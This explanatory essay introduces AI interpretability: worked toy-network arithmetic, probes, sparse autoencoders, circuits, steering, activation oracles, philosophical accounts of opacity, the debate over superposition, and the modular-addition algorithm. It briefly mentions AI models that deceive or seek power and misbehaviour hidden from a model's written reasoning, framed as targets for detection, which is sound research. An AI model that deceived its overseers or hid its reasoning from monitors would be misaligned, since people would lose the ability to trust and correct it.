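# Why Interpretability Matters for AI Systems

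## What a trained network contains and what interpretability studies

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model gets from an input, such as a question or an X-ray, to an output, such as an answer or a diagnosis. Researchers examine the numbers inside a model as well as its outputs. Most current work concerns neural networks, particularly the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but interest in the subject is older than those systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, goes back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn to spread a concept across many units. By 2014, Zeiler and Fergus had found that the early layers of an image model responded to edges and the deeper layers to more complicated patterns. The name "mechanistic interpretability" came into use later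 for the branch that tries to recover the step-by-step computation a network has learned.

Interpretability has something to recover because, as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Even a very small network shows the difference.

### A network with six weights

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total on. Suppose a programmer wants a network that takes in two numbers and outputs how far apart they are, so that 3 and 1 give 2, and 2 and 7 give 5. The network has two neurons in the middle, which each take both inputs and replace a negative total with zero. An output neuron then multiplies their two results by its own weights and adds them. Each of the three neurons has two weights, so the network has six in total.

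Before training, the weights are arbitrary. For example, the first middle neuron might have weights 0.6 and −0.2, the second −0.3 and 0.5, and the output neuron 0.5 and 0.8. With inputs 3 and 1, the first neuron computes 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6. The second computes −0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.4, which becomes 0. The output is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8. The right answer is 2, so the output is 1.2 too low.

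The training program then adjusts the weights. For each weight, it calculates how much the output would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to both the error and that sensitivity. The output neuron's first weight multiplies an incoming 1.6, so its sensitivity is 1.6. With a step size of 0.1 and an error of 1.2, the weight grows by 0.1 × 1.2 × 1.6 = 0.192, to 0.692. By the same rule, the first middle neuron's weights go from 0.6 and −0.2 to 0.78 and −0.14. The second middle neuron contributed nothing to the output, so the weights into and out of it don't change. Given 3 and 1 again, the network outputs about 1.52.

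One of those adjustments went the wrong way. To measure distance, the neuron's second weight must cancel its first, and −0.14 is further from doing that than −0.2 was. Adjustments from other pairs of numbers correct this. After enough pairs, the weights can settle at values such as 1 and −1 for the first middle neuron, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the output. The first neuron then computes how much the first number exceeds the second, the second neuron computes the reverse, and the output neuron adds the two results. This is a correct rule for distance that nobody wrote, since the programmer supplied only the examples, the layout of the neurons and the recipe for adjusting weights.

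Once the network is trained, its weights are the same for every input. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input. The middle neurons compute 2 and 0 when the input is 3 and 1, and 0 and 5 when the input is 2 and 7. These activations last only while the network is processing that input.

A large language model has far more of the same ingredients, including billions of weights. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first and longest stage of training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token, and further training turns it into an assistant. Nearly all such models are transformers, which arrange neurons in layers and keep a running list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result to them, so a token's list after any layer is its starting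 list plus everything added so far. Many interpretability tools take their activations from these lists. A feature is a pattern in a list that represents something, such as a concept or a property of the text.

### Testing, interpreting and explaining

Someone who had never seen the small network's six weights could still run a behavioural test on it, by feeding it pairs of numbers and checking whether the outputs are correct. For language models, such tests include exam-like benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, is also a behavioural method, because that text is output. Barez and colleagues describe behavioural methods as fast, inexpensive and scalable, because the tester runs the model and compares its outputs with reference answers. However, the test set is always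 finite, and the results don't show how the model produces its outputs.

An interpretability researcher examines a network's internals and might report, for example, that the first neuron in the middle layer computes how much the first number exceeds the second. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic work must study the model's internals and test causal claims by changing them, since a correlation would not establish what a part does. Both require access to the internals, which many people lack. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually gets only its outputs.

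When a lender refuses someone a mortgage, the applicant wants to know why that application failed, in terms she can follow and perhaps contest. Many researchers use "explainability" for this kind of answer. *Transparent AI* (2025) defines interpretability as concerning how the model functions internally, and explainability as concerning why it made a particular decision. Practitioners often make a similar distinction. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 people associated interpretability with the model's inner workings regardless of any specific output, and explainability with single predictions and end users.

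Writers disagree, however, about how interpretability relates to explainability. *GFGE* (2026) finds that some treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some treat explainability as the precondition, and others use the words interchangeably. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises Zhou and Danks's argument that interpretability depends on who is interpreting the model, rather than being a fixed property of it, because engineers, users and the people a system affects have different goals.

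The two questions are worth keeping separate, because a good answer to one may be useless for the other. A diagram of a credit model's internal connections will not help the applicant, and a list of the factors that counted against her does not show how the model combined them. Such lists usually come from input attribution, a family of methods that score each part of the input by its influence on the output. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different accounts of the same prediction, so the explanation the applicant receives may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computed.

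### The tools

The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe. A researcher runs many inputs through a model, labels each input for some property, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. In the small network, a probe for "the first number is larger" would only have to check whether the first middle neuron is above zero. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

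Probes find only what somebody thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and is trained to rebuild the original list from them. Human researchers or another AI model then work out what each feature stands for from the inputs that activate it most. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The features Anthropic has found this way include one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent.

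The usual reason for training a second network, instead of studying the first one's neurons directly, is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and single neurons make little sense. Nick Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the evidence for superposition. He has since worked on language models with colleagues at the company Goodfire, and their paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons in these models can have short, accurate descriptions.

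A circuit is a set of parts, such as features or neurons, and the connections between them that together carry out one computation. To find one, researchers run the model on a single prompt, or on a batch of prompts that require the same ability, and diagram which components fed into which. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates an "Austin" feature.

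A diagram like that is a hypothesis until somebody tests it with an intervention, which means editing an activation or a weight, running the model, and comparing the new output with the old one. Forcing the second middle neuron of the small network to zero changes the output for 2 and 7 from 5 to 0, but the output for 3 and 1 is still 2. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar intervention on a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor Claude's answer, but the researchers found a pattern for it partway through the layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The answer would have stayed at 8 if the later layers had ignored the pattern.

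Steering is an intervention meant to change a model's behavior without changing its weights. An engineer chooses a direction in the activations, often a feature, and adds or subtracts it while the model runs. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Most of these tools produce scores, feature lists or diagrams that researchers must then interpret. Other methods aim to get readable text directly from the activations. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about activations, though only on a narrow task. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, extended that work to a wider range of questions. The team trained language models to take in another model's activations and a question about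 them, both question and answer being in ordinary English. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after a passage. In one test, the oracle had to identify a secret word from the activations of models that other researchers had trained to hint at the word without stating it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that worked from internals. Scores like these are hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that.

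A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in text without being given a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Text could score well without being readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised drift. The explanations still sometimes contain details that were never in the input, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises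 reading them for recurring themes and checking those by other means.

The spider experiment used a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Given the activations at one layer, the lens outputs a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published a version in *Circuits Updates* that identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

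### Three claims about what the tools are good for

Advocates of interpretability make three claims, any one of which could be true without the others. A researcher might learn a lot about a model and still be unable to say whether it is safe, or might find a fault and be unable to fix it. Barez and colleagues complain that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call largely untested.

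The first claim is that a model's internals show what it learned in training, including things its developers did not intend and its outputs do not reveal. These things may be useful as well as dangerous. For example, a model trained on chess or Go may have found solutions that no human player knows, and people could learn from them.

The second claim is that internal evidence helps people decide whether to release or adopt a model. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the weights and decide what to release. Amodei hopes for a pre-release check, something like a brain scan, that would detect tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Hospitals, banks and other adopters decide whether to rely on a model, usually one that someone else trained. The law limits their choice in some uses, such as Amodei's example of mortgage assessments,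 where decisions must be explainable and models that nobody can see into are therefore ruled out. Regulators decide what developers must test or disclose. Amodei thinks it is too early for them to require scans, because it is unclear what such a law should require, and would have them make companies publish how they use interpretability in testing.

The third claim is that if engineers can find the cause of a fault inside a model, they can correct the training data, remove an unwanted capability or steer the model away from a behaviour, then look inside again to see whether the change worked. Amodei compares this to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which for years aimed at a full account of how networks work, now puts much of its effort into tracing unwanted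 behaviour to its causes and catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not mention.

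## How a system can be built by people and still not be understood by them

People outside the field, Amodei writes, are often surprised and alarmed to learn that AI developers don't understand how their own creations work. Their surprise rests on a reasonable-looking argument:

1. Whoever builds a thing understands how it does what it does.
2. Engineers built this language model.
3. Therefore, some engineers understand how this language model does what it does.

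The conclusion (3) is false, because when a model summarises a financial document, no engineer can say in detail why it produced one word rather than another. Since the conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2, at least one of them must be false.

The argument that engineers must understand language models because they built them relies on two different meanings of "build". A watchmaker builds a watch by choosing each wheel for a purpose, and someone who works that way can usually explain the result. Engineers design a language model's architecture (the number of layers and neurons and how these connect), gather the training data, and write the procedure that adjusts the weights. Running that procedure produces the computation that turns a question into an answer. We can still say that the engineers built the model, but a person can reliably build something in this looser sense without knowing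 how it works inside. If "build" means what the watchmaker does, then builders may understand what they build, but engineers don't build language models in that sense.

A learned computation stays mysterious only if it is also hard to read after training. Nobody wrote the rule in the six-weight network that measures distance, yet anyone can read it off the weights. A large language model is hard to read partly because it has billions of weights and partly, many researchers think, because of how it packs in what it has learned.

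Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because a human programmed it. He quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, one of the first people to attempt a systematic study of networks' insides, as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The contrast is slightly too simple, because ordinary programs have bugs that nobody intended, and probably no single employee of a large bank understands all of its software. Still, somebody wrote each line of a traditional program for a reason, whereas nobody chose the individual weights in a language model that way.

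People partly understand these systems. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a model performs and what procedure produced its weights. Researchers have also worked out how some very small networks compute their answers, including one trained on modular addition. For large models, they lack an intermediate description that connects the arithmetic to the behaviour.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers were writing about this kind of ignorance before large language models existed. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) examines simulations, in which a computer may run far more steps than any scientist could check. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. The process is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes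 that knowledge impossible.

The statement "this model is opaque" is incomplete, a little like "this town is far away", because opacity depends on who is studying the model and when. The same model can be opaque to a customer and less so to a researcher who has the weights, and it can be opaque to that researcher this year but not in ten years.

The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant, and whether a language model counts as essentially opaque depends on that choice. If the relevant elements are the individual multiplications, the model is essentially opaque to humans, and no amount of research will change that. Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has published, performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or about 32 billion. A person who checked one every second would need about a thousand years to get through a single token.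 If the relevant elements are instead features and circuits, and a manageable list of them accounts for what the model does, then the opacity is ordinary ignorance, which research could remove. The definition can't settle whether such a list exists, because that depends on the models themselves.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity because they need different remedies. Companies and states may keep a system secret, people may lack the technical training to understand it, or the difficulty may come from machine learning itself at the scale where it becomes useful.

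Publication has removed much of the secrecy around Qwen3-32B, but not all of it. A company can release a model's weights without its training data, which someone may need to find out where the model picked up a habit. Technical illiteracy still shuts out most of the public, although a course or a hired expert would help. The last source of opacity affects even Alibaba's own engineers, who have the weights, the data and the technical training but still can't explain how the model does most of what it does. Laws that force companies to disclose more and programmes that teach more people to code wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

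Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person might have about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

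Someone who downloads Qwen3-32B can get a great deal of run transparency. She can record every activation for any prompt, then run the prompt again with one number changed. No biologist can do this with a brain. She also has structural transparency for the part humans wrote, because the code that runs a transformer is fairly short and a competent programmer can follow it. But that code only tells the computer how to apply the weights. Even with a nearly complete record of each run, she still doesn't know what algorithm the model has learned, which functional transparency would require, or how the weights implement it.

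### A program, a plant and a chip

If this account is right, it should also give sensible answers about things other than neural networks.

A programmer writes a payroll program in readable source code, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, usually dropping the comments and most of the names. A stranger who has only the compiled file can run it and watch what it does, but will struggle to say how it works. There is no paradox here, because the programmer who built it does understand it. Under Humphreys' definition, the program is opaque to the stranger but not to the programmer. If the programmer dies and the source code is lost, the program becomes opaque to everybody, although nothing in it has changed.

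*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) revisits an early paper by Elhage and colleagues, which likened mechanistic interpretability to turning complicated binaries (compiled files) back into readable source code. The comparison may be optimistic. Someone who reverse-engineers a payroll program knows that a human wrote it and can expect to find human habits in it, such as separate routines for tax and overtime. A trained network never had source code, so there may be no tidy version to recover.

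A bred plant is a closer comparison to a language model. Farmers in the Americas grew sweet corn for generations before geneticists traced its sweetness to mutations that slow the conversion of sugar into starch. By choosing which seeds to save, the farmers reliably got the crop they wanted. They made it in a loose sense, but they had no idea how it worked. Premise 1 fails here just as it does for language models. The example also makes it hard to agree with Amodei that developers' ignorance of their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented" in the history of technology. The range of things people ask such a poorly understood product to do may be new, however.

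Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The comparison is inexact, because a gardener starts from a seed with a long evolutionary history, whereas training starts from arbitrary numbers. A plant is also much harder to investigate than a network, since nobody can copy a plant perfectly, stop it halfway through a process and change one molecule.

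A study of a microprocessor gives some reason to doubt that this advantage is decisive. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered several early home computers. Engineers designed the chip deliberately and know how it works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against a known answer. They simulated all of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record everything that happened in the chip, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

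In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start, much as neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. Losing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while losing any one of a similar number made no difference. Other transistors stopped only one game when disabled. It would be wrong to call any of these a *Donkey Kong* transistor, because they do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happened to depend on a job that the others didn't need. Jonas and Kording also measured correlations, looked for transistors that tracked the brightness of the screen, and compressed the recordings into a few main patterns. They found plenty of structure in the data, but not the chip's organisation, in which transistors form logic gates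 and gates form adders and registers.

The chip's designers could explain it because they had put each part there for a reason. Researchers who set that knowledge aside couldn't recover the explanation, even with perfect recordings. Understanding of the chip came from its design, and nobody designed the computation that a language model learns.

This should worry interpretability researchers only to a degree. The chip is general-purpose hardware, and the instructions for *Donkey Kong* were stored in separate memory, so nobody should have expected to find the game in the transistors. What a language model has learned is in the weights that researchers examine. They can also run more delicate experiments than removing a part, like the one that swapped "spider" for "ant" and changed the number of legs in the answer. And better methods did work on the 6502. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip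 and reconstructed its wiring from the pictures, and Jonas and Kording's simulation relied on their work. The study is best read as a warning about labels. A part can matter for a behaviour without being *for* that behaviour, whether it is a transistor or a neuron that someone has named after cars.

### Three features in two numbers

A language model's size alone would make it hard to understand. For several years, most researchers also believed its parts were jumbled. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers moved from image models to language models in 2021, they found that some neurons had clear meanings but the vast majority mixed many different words and concepts. Researchers call these mixed neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, which a small calculation can illustrate.

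Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. With two features there would be no difficulty, since each could have a number to itself. To fit in a third, the network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a feature as its direction, and stores several features by adding their directions together. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only A is present, the layer holds (1, 0). Reading A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is right. Reading B gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although B is absent, and reading C also gives −0.5. This unwanted −0.5 is interference. It does no harm here, because neurons like those in the six-weight network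 replace negative totals with zero, so the readings become 1, 0 and 0.

Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If A and B are both present, the layer's values are (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their directions add up to (0, 0), so none of them can be detected.

Whether it is worth fitting three features into two numbers depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 1 input out of 100, independently of the others. Among a million inputs, about 29,400 contain exactly one feature, and the network reads all of those perfectly. About 297 contain two features and about one contains all three, so the network goes wrong roughly 300 times. A network that gave A and B a number each and ignored C would go wrong on all 10,000 inputs that contain C. But if each feature were present half the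 time, two or more would coincide on 500,000 of the million inputs, and the network that ignored C would also fail on 500,000, so sharing numbers would have no advantage. Sharing is worthwhile when features are rare, and most concepts are rare enough, as with the Golden Gate Bridge, which is the subject of very few sentences.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features of varying importance through two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Real models have far more numbers to work with. With 4,096 of them, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64, so a model could in principle store many more features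 than it has numbers, with a little noise.

The problem is greater for a researcher. In the small example, the first stored number is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when either B or C is. A researcher who looked only at that number would see it change with three unrelated things and might conclude that it meant nothing. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover A, B and C from such a mixture.

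Knowing the features wouldn't explain everything either. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features affect one another through a transformer's running lists, which have fewer numbers than there are features. As a result, researchers calculating how strongly one feature influences another can find large connections between features that never occur together in real text. These connections seem to have a function but are only a by-product of features sharing the same numbers. Anthropic had earlier found many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

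The calculation also assumes that each feature has one direction and that a larger amount in that direction means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives reason to be careful with these assumptions. He trained a single steering direction that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two directions that each produced one task but produced an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt accepts that probes and steering often work well, but in the model he tested, not every direction represented varying amounts of a single concept.

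### Cammarata's case that neurons are legible

The case for superposition began with particular neurons in an image model called InceptionV1. Cammarata, who studied those neurons and worked on the model with Olah, has changed his mind, and he explained why in an essay of about 26,000 words in October 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised the essay, and that one OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

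The most famous example of a polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. He also withdraws his interpretation of the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from those neurons, but on a second look, none of them did.

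Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, a model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. He kept its size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other engineers had devised to help deep layers learn, and he says that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition explained the uninterpretable neurons, individual neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, he reports, they covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

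One researcher proposes that neurons in language models grow offshoots during training, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things, but each step led naturally to the next.

Neurons in current models can output negative as well as positive numbers, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately, as "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues couldn't yet explain 2 to 4%. He says the 90% depends on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as one thing, and offers it as a rough guide. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of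 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the two results aren't comparable because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed in between.

His colleagues' follow-up paper is more careful. Tigges and colleagues studied a model from the same family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons in use, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that most have one role that matters much more than any other.

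Shone and Dunlap (2026) found something similar in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, so its effect is the same even though the neuron looks polysemantic from the topics that activate it. Across their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

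*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are second networks trained to imitate a layer using features that are rarely active. Researchers had turned to such tools as an alternative to studying neurons, but many of the resulting features were near-copies of single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of six neurons that work together and largely control predictions on prompts involving the article "an". On a scale where 0 means no change in the model's predictions, removing the six gave a median of 4.99, while keeping them and four always-active neurons but removing all the other neurons in the same six layers gave only 0.053.

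Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into simpler parts, describes one in a small Gemma model that responds to both web-page styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A defender of Cammarata could call the second a broad "technical" neuron, which would fit what he saw in small image models. The first is harder to explain as a single broad category, although no one seems to have traced how it developed during training.

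*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* also reports that several well-known researchers are unpersuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, though a year earlier, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) had written that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

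Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons whose job someone can describe. A person could describe every neuron and still not understand the model, just as they could know what every word in a legal code means and have no idea how a court would rule. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, using the 2.9% rise in error from Tigges and colleagues' test as a limit. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each of those had a one-line description, nobody could take in 286,000 lines for every token. An explanation of a single behaviour may need far fewer, as the six neurons for "an" suggest, but researchers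 would have to find the right ones each time. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and researchers disagree about whether anyone should try to reverse-engineer a whole model.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running lists, which every layer has to share, but not in the neurons. Her main reason is that interference everywhere would create too much noise for the model to work. If she is right, Cammarata's clean neurons and Turner and colleagues' misleading connections can exist in the same network.

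Premise 1 still fails, because nobody designed the "do it yourself" neuron. It is legible because somebody examined it after training. Cammarata's evidence bears on whether the opacity of language models is essential, in Humphreys' sense, or only reflects what people happen to know so far. It favours the second, more hopeful answer, at least for individual neurons. Most of that evidence comes from models with public weights. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, where Burrell's first source of opacity, secrecy, still applies.

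## What counts as understanding a model

"Understanding a model" can mean more than the two things that Hilton and Cammarata measured. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished four meanings.

In the strictest sense, a person understands a model if they can use its weights to work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. A person can do this by hand for the six-weight network but not for Qwen3-32B. Size matters more here than the type of model, so a decision tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a small neural network, even though decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

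A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Cammarata's 90% is roughly a claim about decomposability. But the apparent meaning of a weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes. A simple model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive weight, as if vaccines caused flu, because frail people are more likely to get vaccinated. The weight may turn negative once the model also includes age and weak immunity.

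Understanding a model might instead mean understanding its training algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will find a single best set of weights. Deep learning had no such guarantees when Lipton wrote, and it still has few.

The mortgage applicant wants one output explained after the fact, which Lipton calls post-hoc interpretation. A diagnostic system might give such an explanation by pointing to similar tumours in past patients. It can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the system works. People also explain their own decisions after the fact, and not always honestly. Lipton mentions admissions decisions credited to "leadership", a reason that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

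Much interpretability research instead looks for the missing description that links a language model's arithmetic to its behaviour. This description belongs at the middle of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies to neural networks. The top level is the goal, or what the system computes and why. The middle level is the algorithm, including how the system represents its inputs, and the bottom level is the implementation. For example, the six-weight network's goal is to find the distance between two numbers. Its algorithm is to work out how much each number exceeds the other and add the results. Its implementation is six weights and a chip that multiplies by them.

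### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete attempts to recover an algorithm concerns a network that adds numbers modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 70 + 60 makes 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

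The method is easiest to follow on a dial with 12 hours. Put each number n at an angle of 30n degrees, and store the cosine and sine of that angle instead of the number. Then 11 becomes (0.87, −0.5) and 3 becomes (0, 1). Two identities from school trigonometry add the angles:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 11 and 3, the cosine of the sum is 0.87 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the sine is −0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. Those are the coordinates of 60 degrees, the position of 2 on a clock, which is the correct answer for 11 + 3. The answer wraps round without a step that subtracts 12, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees are the same point on the circle.

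The network finds the answer by scoring every candidate. It multiplies the cosine of the sum by the cosine of the candidate, does the same with the sines, and adds the two products. By another identity, this score is the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate, so it is highest when they coincide. Here 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the dial, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too small a gap to separate them reliably. The network therefore uses five dials, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. If the dials count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network, the score for a candidate c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five key frequencies k. For 70 + 60, the right answer, 17, scores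 1 on every dial and 5 in total, while 18 totals about −2. 25 scores 0.998 on the first dial, almost the same as 17, but it scores −0.99 on the second and only 1.4 in total.

This explanation needs evidence that the network works this way. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights that encode the inputs had a sizeable component at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. They then ran ablations, which remove or replace part of a model. Removing any of these five frequencies from the output scores sharply raised the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 433 neurons with values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. When they deleted the ten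 directions that carry the sines and cosines for the five dials, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 numbers.

Understanding the five-dial algorithm doesn't require following how the network implements it. Even this small network has about 225,000 weights, so simulating it by hand at one multiplication a second would take around three days for a single sum. A person with a calculator could carry out the algorithm itself in a few minutes.

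It also explained grokking, a pattern that had puzzled researchers. The network answered its training pairs perfectly almost at once but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved. By measuring how much of the performance came from the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been building the algorithm steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, even though its scores on unseen pairs showed no sign of progress during that period.

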